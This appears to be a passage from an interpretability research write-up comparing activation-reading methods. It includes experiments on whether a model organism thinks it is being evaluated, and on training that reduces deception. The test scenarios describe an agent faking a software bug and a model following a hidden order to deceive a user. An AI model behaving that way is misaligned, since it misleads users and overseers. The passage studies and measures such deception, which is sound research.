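| The concept appears, but swapping it has no effect | The model may not use it, or the swap may be too weak. |
| The concept is missing here, but the lens finds it in similar prompts where the model must use it | The explanation is doubtful and needs a test with another method. |
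| The lens doesn't find the concept even in those prompts | The lens cannot test this explanation. |

When a concept with a longer name is missing from the J-lens readout, a template or an ordinary probe can supply the direction for the swap. If swapping that direction changes the answer as predicted, the explanation may be right even though the readout contained nothing relevant.

### Readers that answer in sentences

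An activation oracle is a copy of the model with a small trained add-on that answers questions about an activation. In principle, its answers can include the relations between concepts that a J-lens readout leaves out. Donnelly and colleagues inserted activations from their model organism into the oracle's first layer and asked the oracle whether the organism believed it was in evaluation or deployment.

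The oracle's median AUC of 0.632 was the lowest in the table above. With the add-on switched off, the same scoring method gave 0.362, but the best of the 18 methods gave 0.580. The oracle's training therefore added little that the original model couldn't already extract from the activation. The order of the two options could also bias the answer, so the researchers tried both orders.

Like any language model, such a reader can also produce a plausible answer that the activation doesn't support. An invented answer can be hard to tell from a real finding that other methods miss. Gurnee and colleagues ran into this problem when they gave an automated investigator 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. The investigator could read activations with either the J-lens or a natural-language autoencoder. The two methods did about equally well on four of the transcripts.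 On the other two, the J-lens scored 4.5 and 6.0, while the autoencoder scored 10.0 and 9.9.

In one of those two, a user writes in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m., and the model replies in Russian. According to the autoencoder, the model represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka". The J-lens readouts at those early positions contained no words specific to Russian. The investigator lost points for reporting this absence because the benchmark took its correct answers from the autoencoder's findings. The J-lens may have missed a real representation, or the autoencoder's finding may be false.

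It makes sense to treat a sentence from such a reader as a hypothesis and test it the same way as the model's own explanation. For the vodka example, researchers could swap "Russian" for "French" at the early positions, using J-lens directions as well as a separately trained probe, and see whether the model replies in French.

### Training what a model would say if asked

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say about a situation should also change how it behaves in that situation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by applying counterfactual reflection training to Haiku 4.5.

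They stopped the model at a random turn in each of 10,000 tasks and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get a good answer, they gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection on the task. They then deleted the principles from the examples and trained the model only to produce the reflection. The training included no demonstrations of honest behaviour on the tasks themselves.

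In one test, the model had to summarise a session in which an agent had faked a software bug. In the other, it played a professional whose instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user. Neither test asked the model to reflect. After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the readouts before the model replied. To find out whether they affected the model's honesty, the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words in the first test and 63 in the second. Scores run from 0 for full honesty to 1 for full deception.

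| Test | Original model | After training | Original, words removed | After training, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a faked bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden order to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the faked bugs, removing the words cancelled nearly all of the improvement and left the original model unchanged. This is good evidence that the new internal content caused the change in behaviour. The second test is less clear, because removing the words also made the original model more deceptive. With the words removed from both models, the gap between them was still 0.25, down from 0.33, so most of that improvement depended on something else.

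The experiment gives some reason to expect a link between what a model would say and how it acts, but it doesn't show that a model's explanations are accurate. The reflections in the training data came from written principles and the details of each task, and nobody checked them against the model's activations. Training brought the model's behaviour closer to what it had learned to say. The same procedure could test whether training also made the model better at describing how it reached an answer, by comparing explanations from before and after training.
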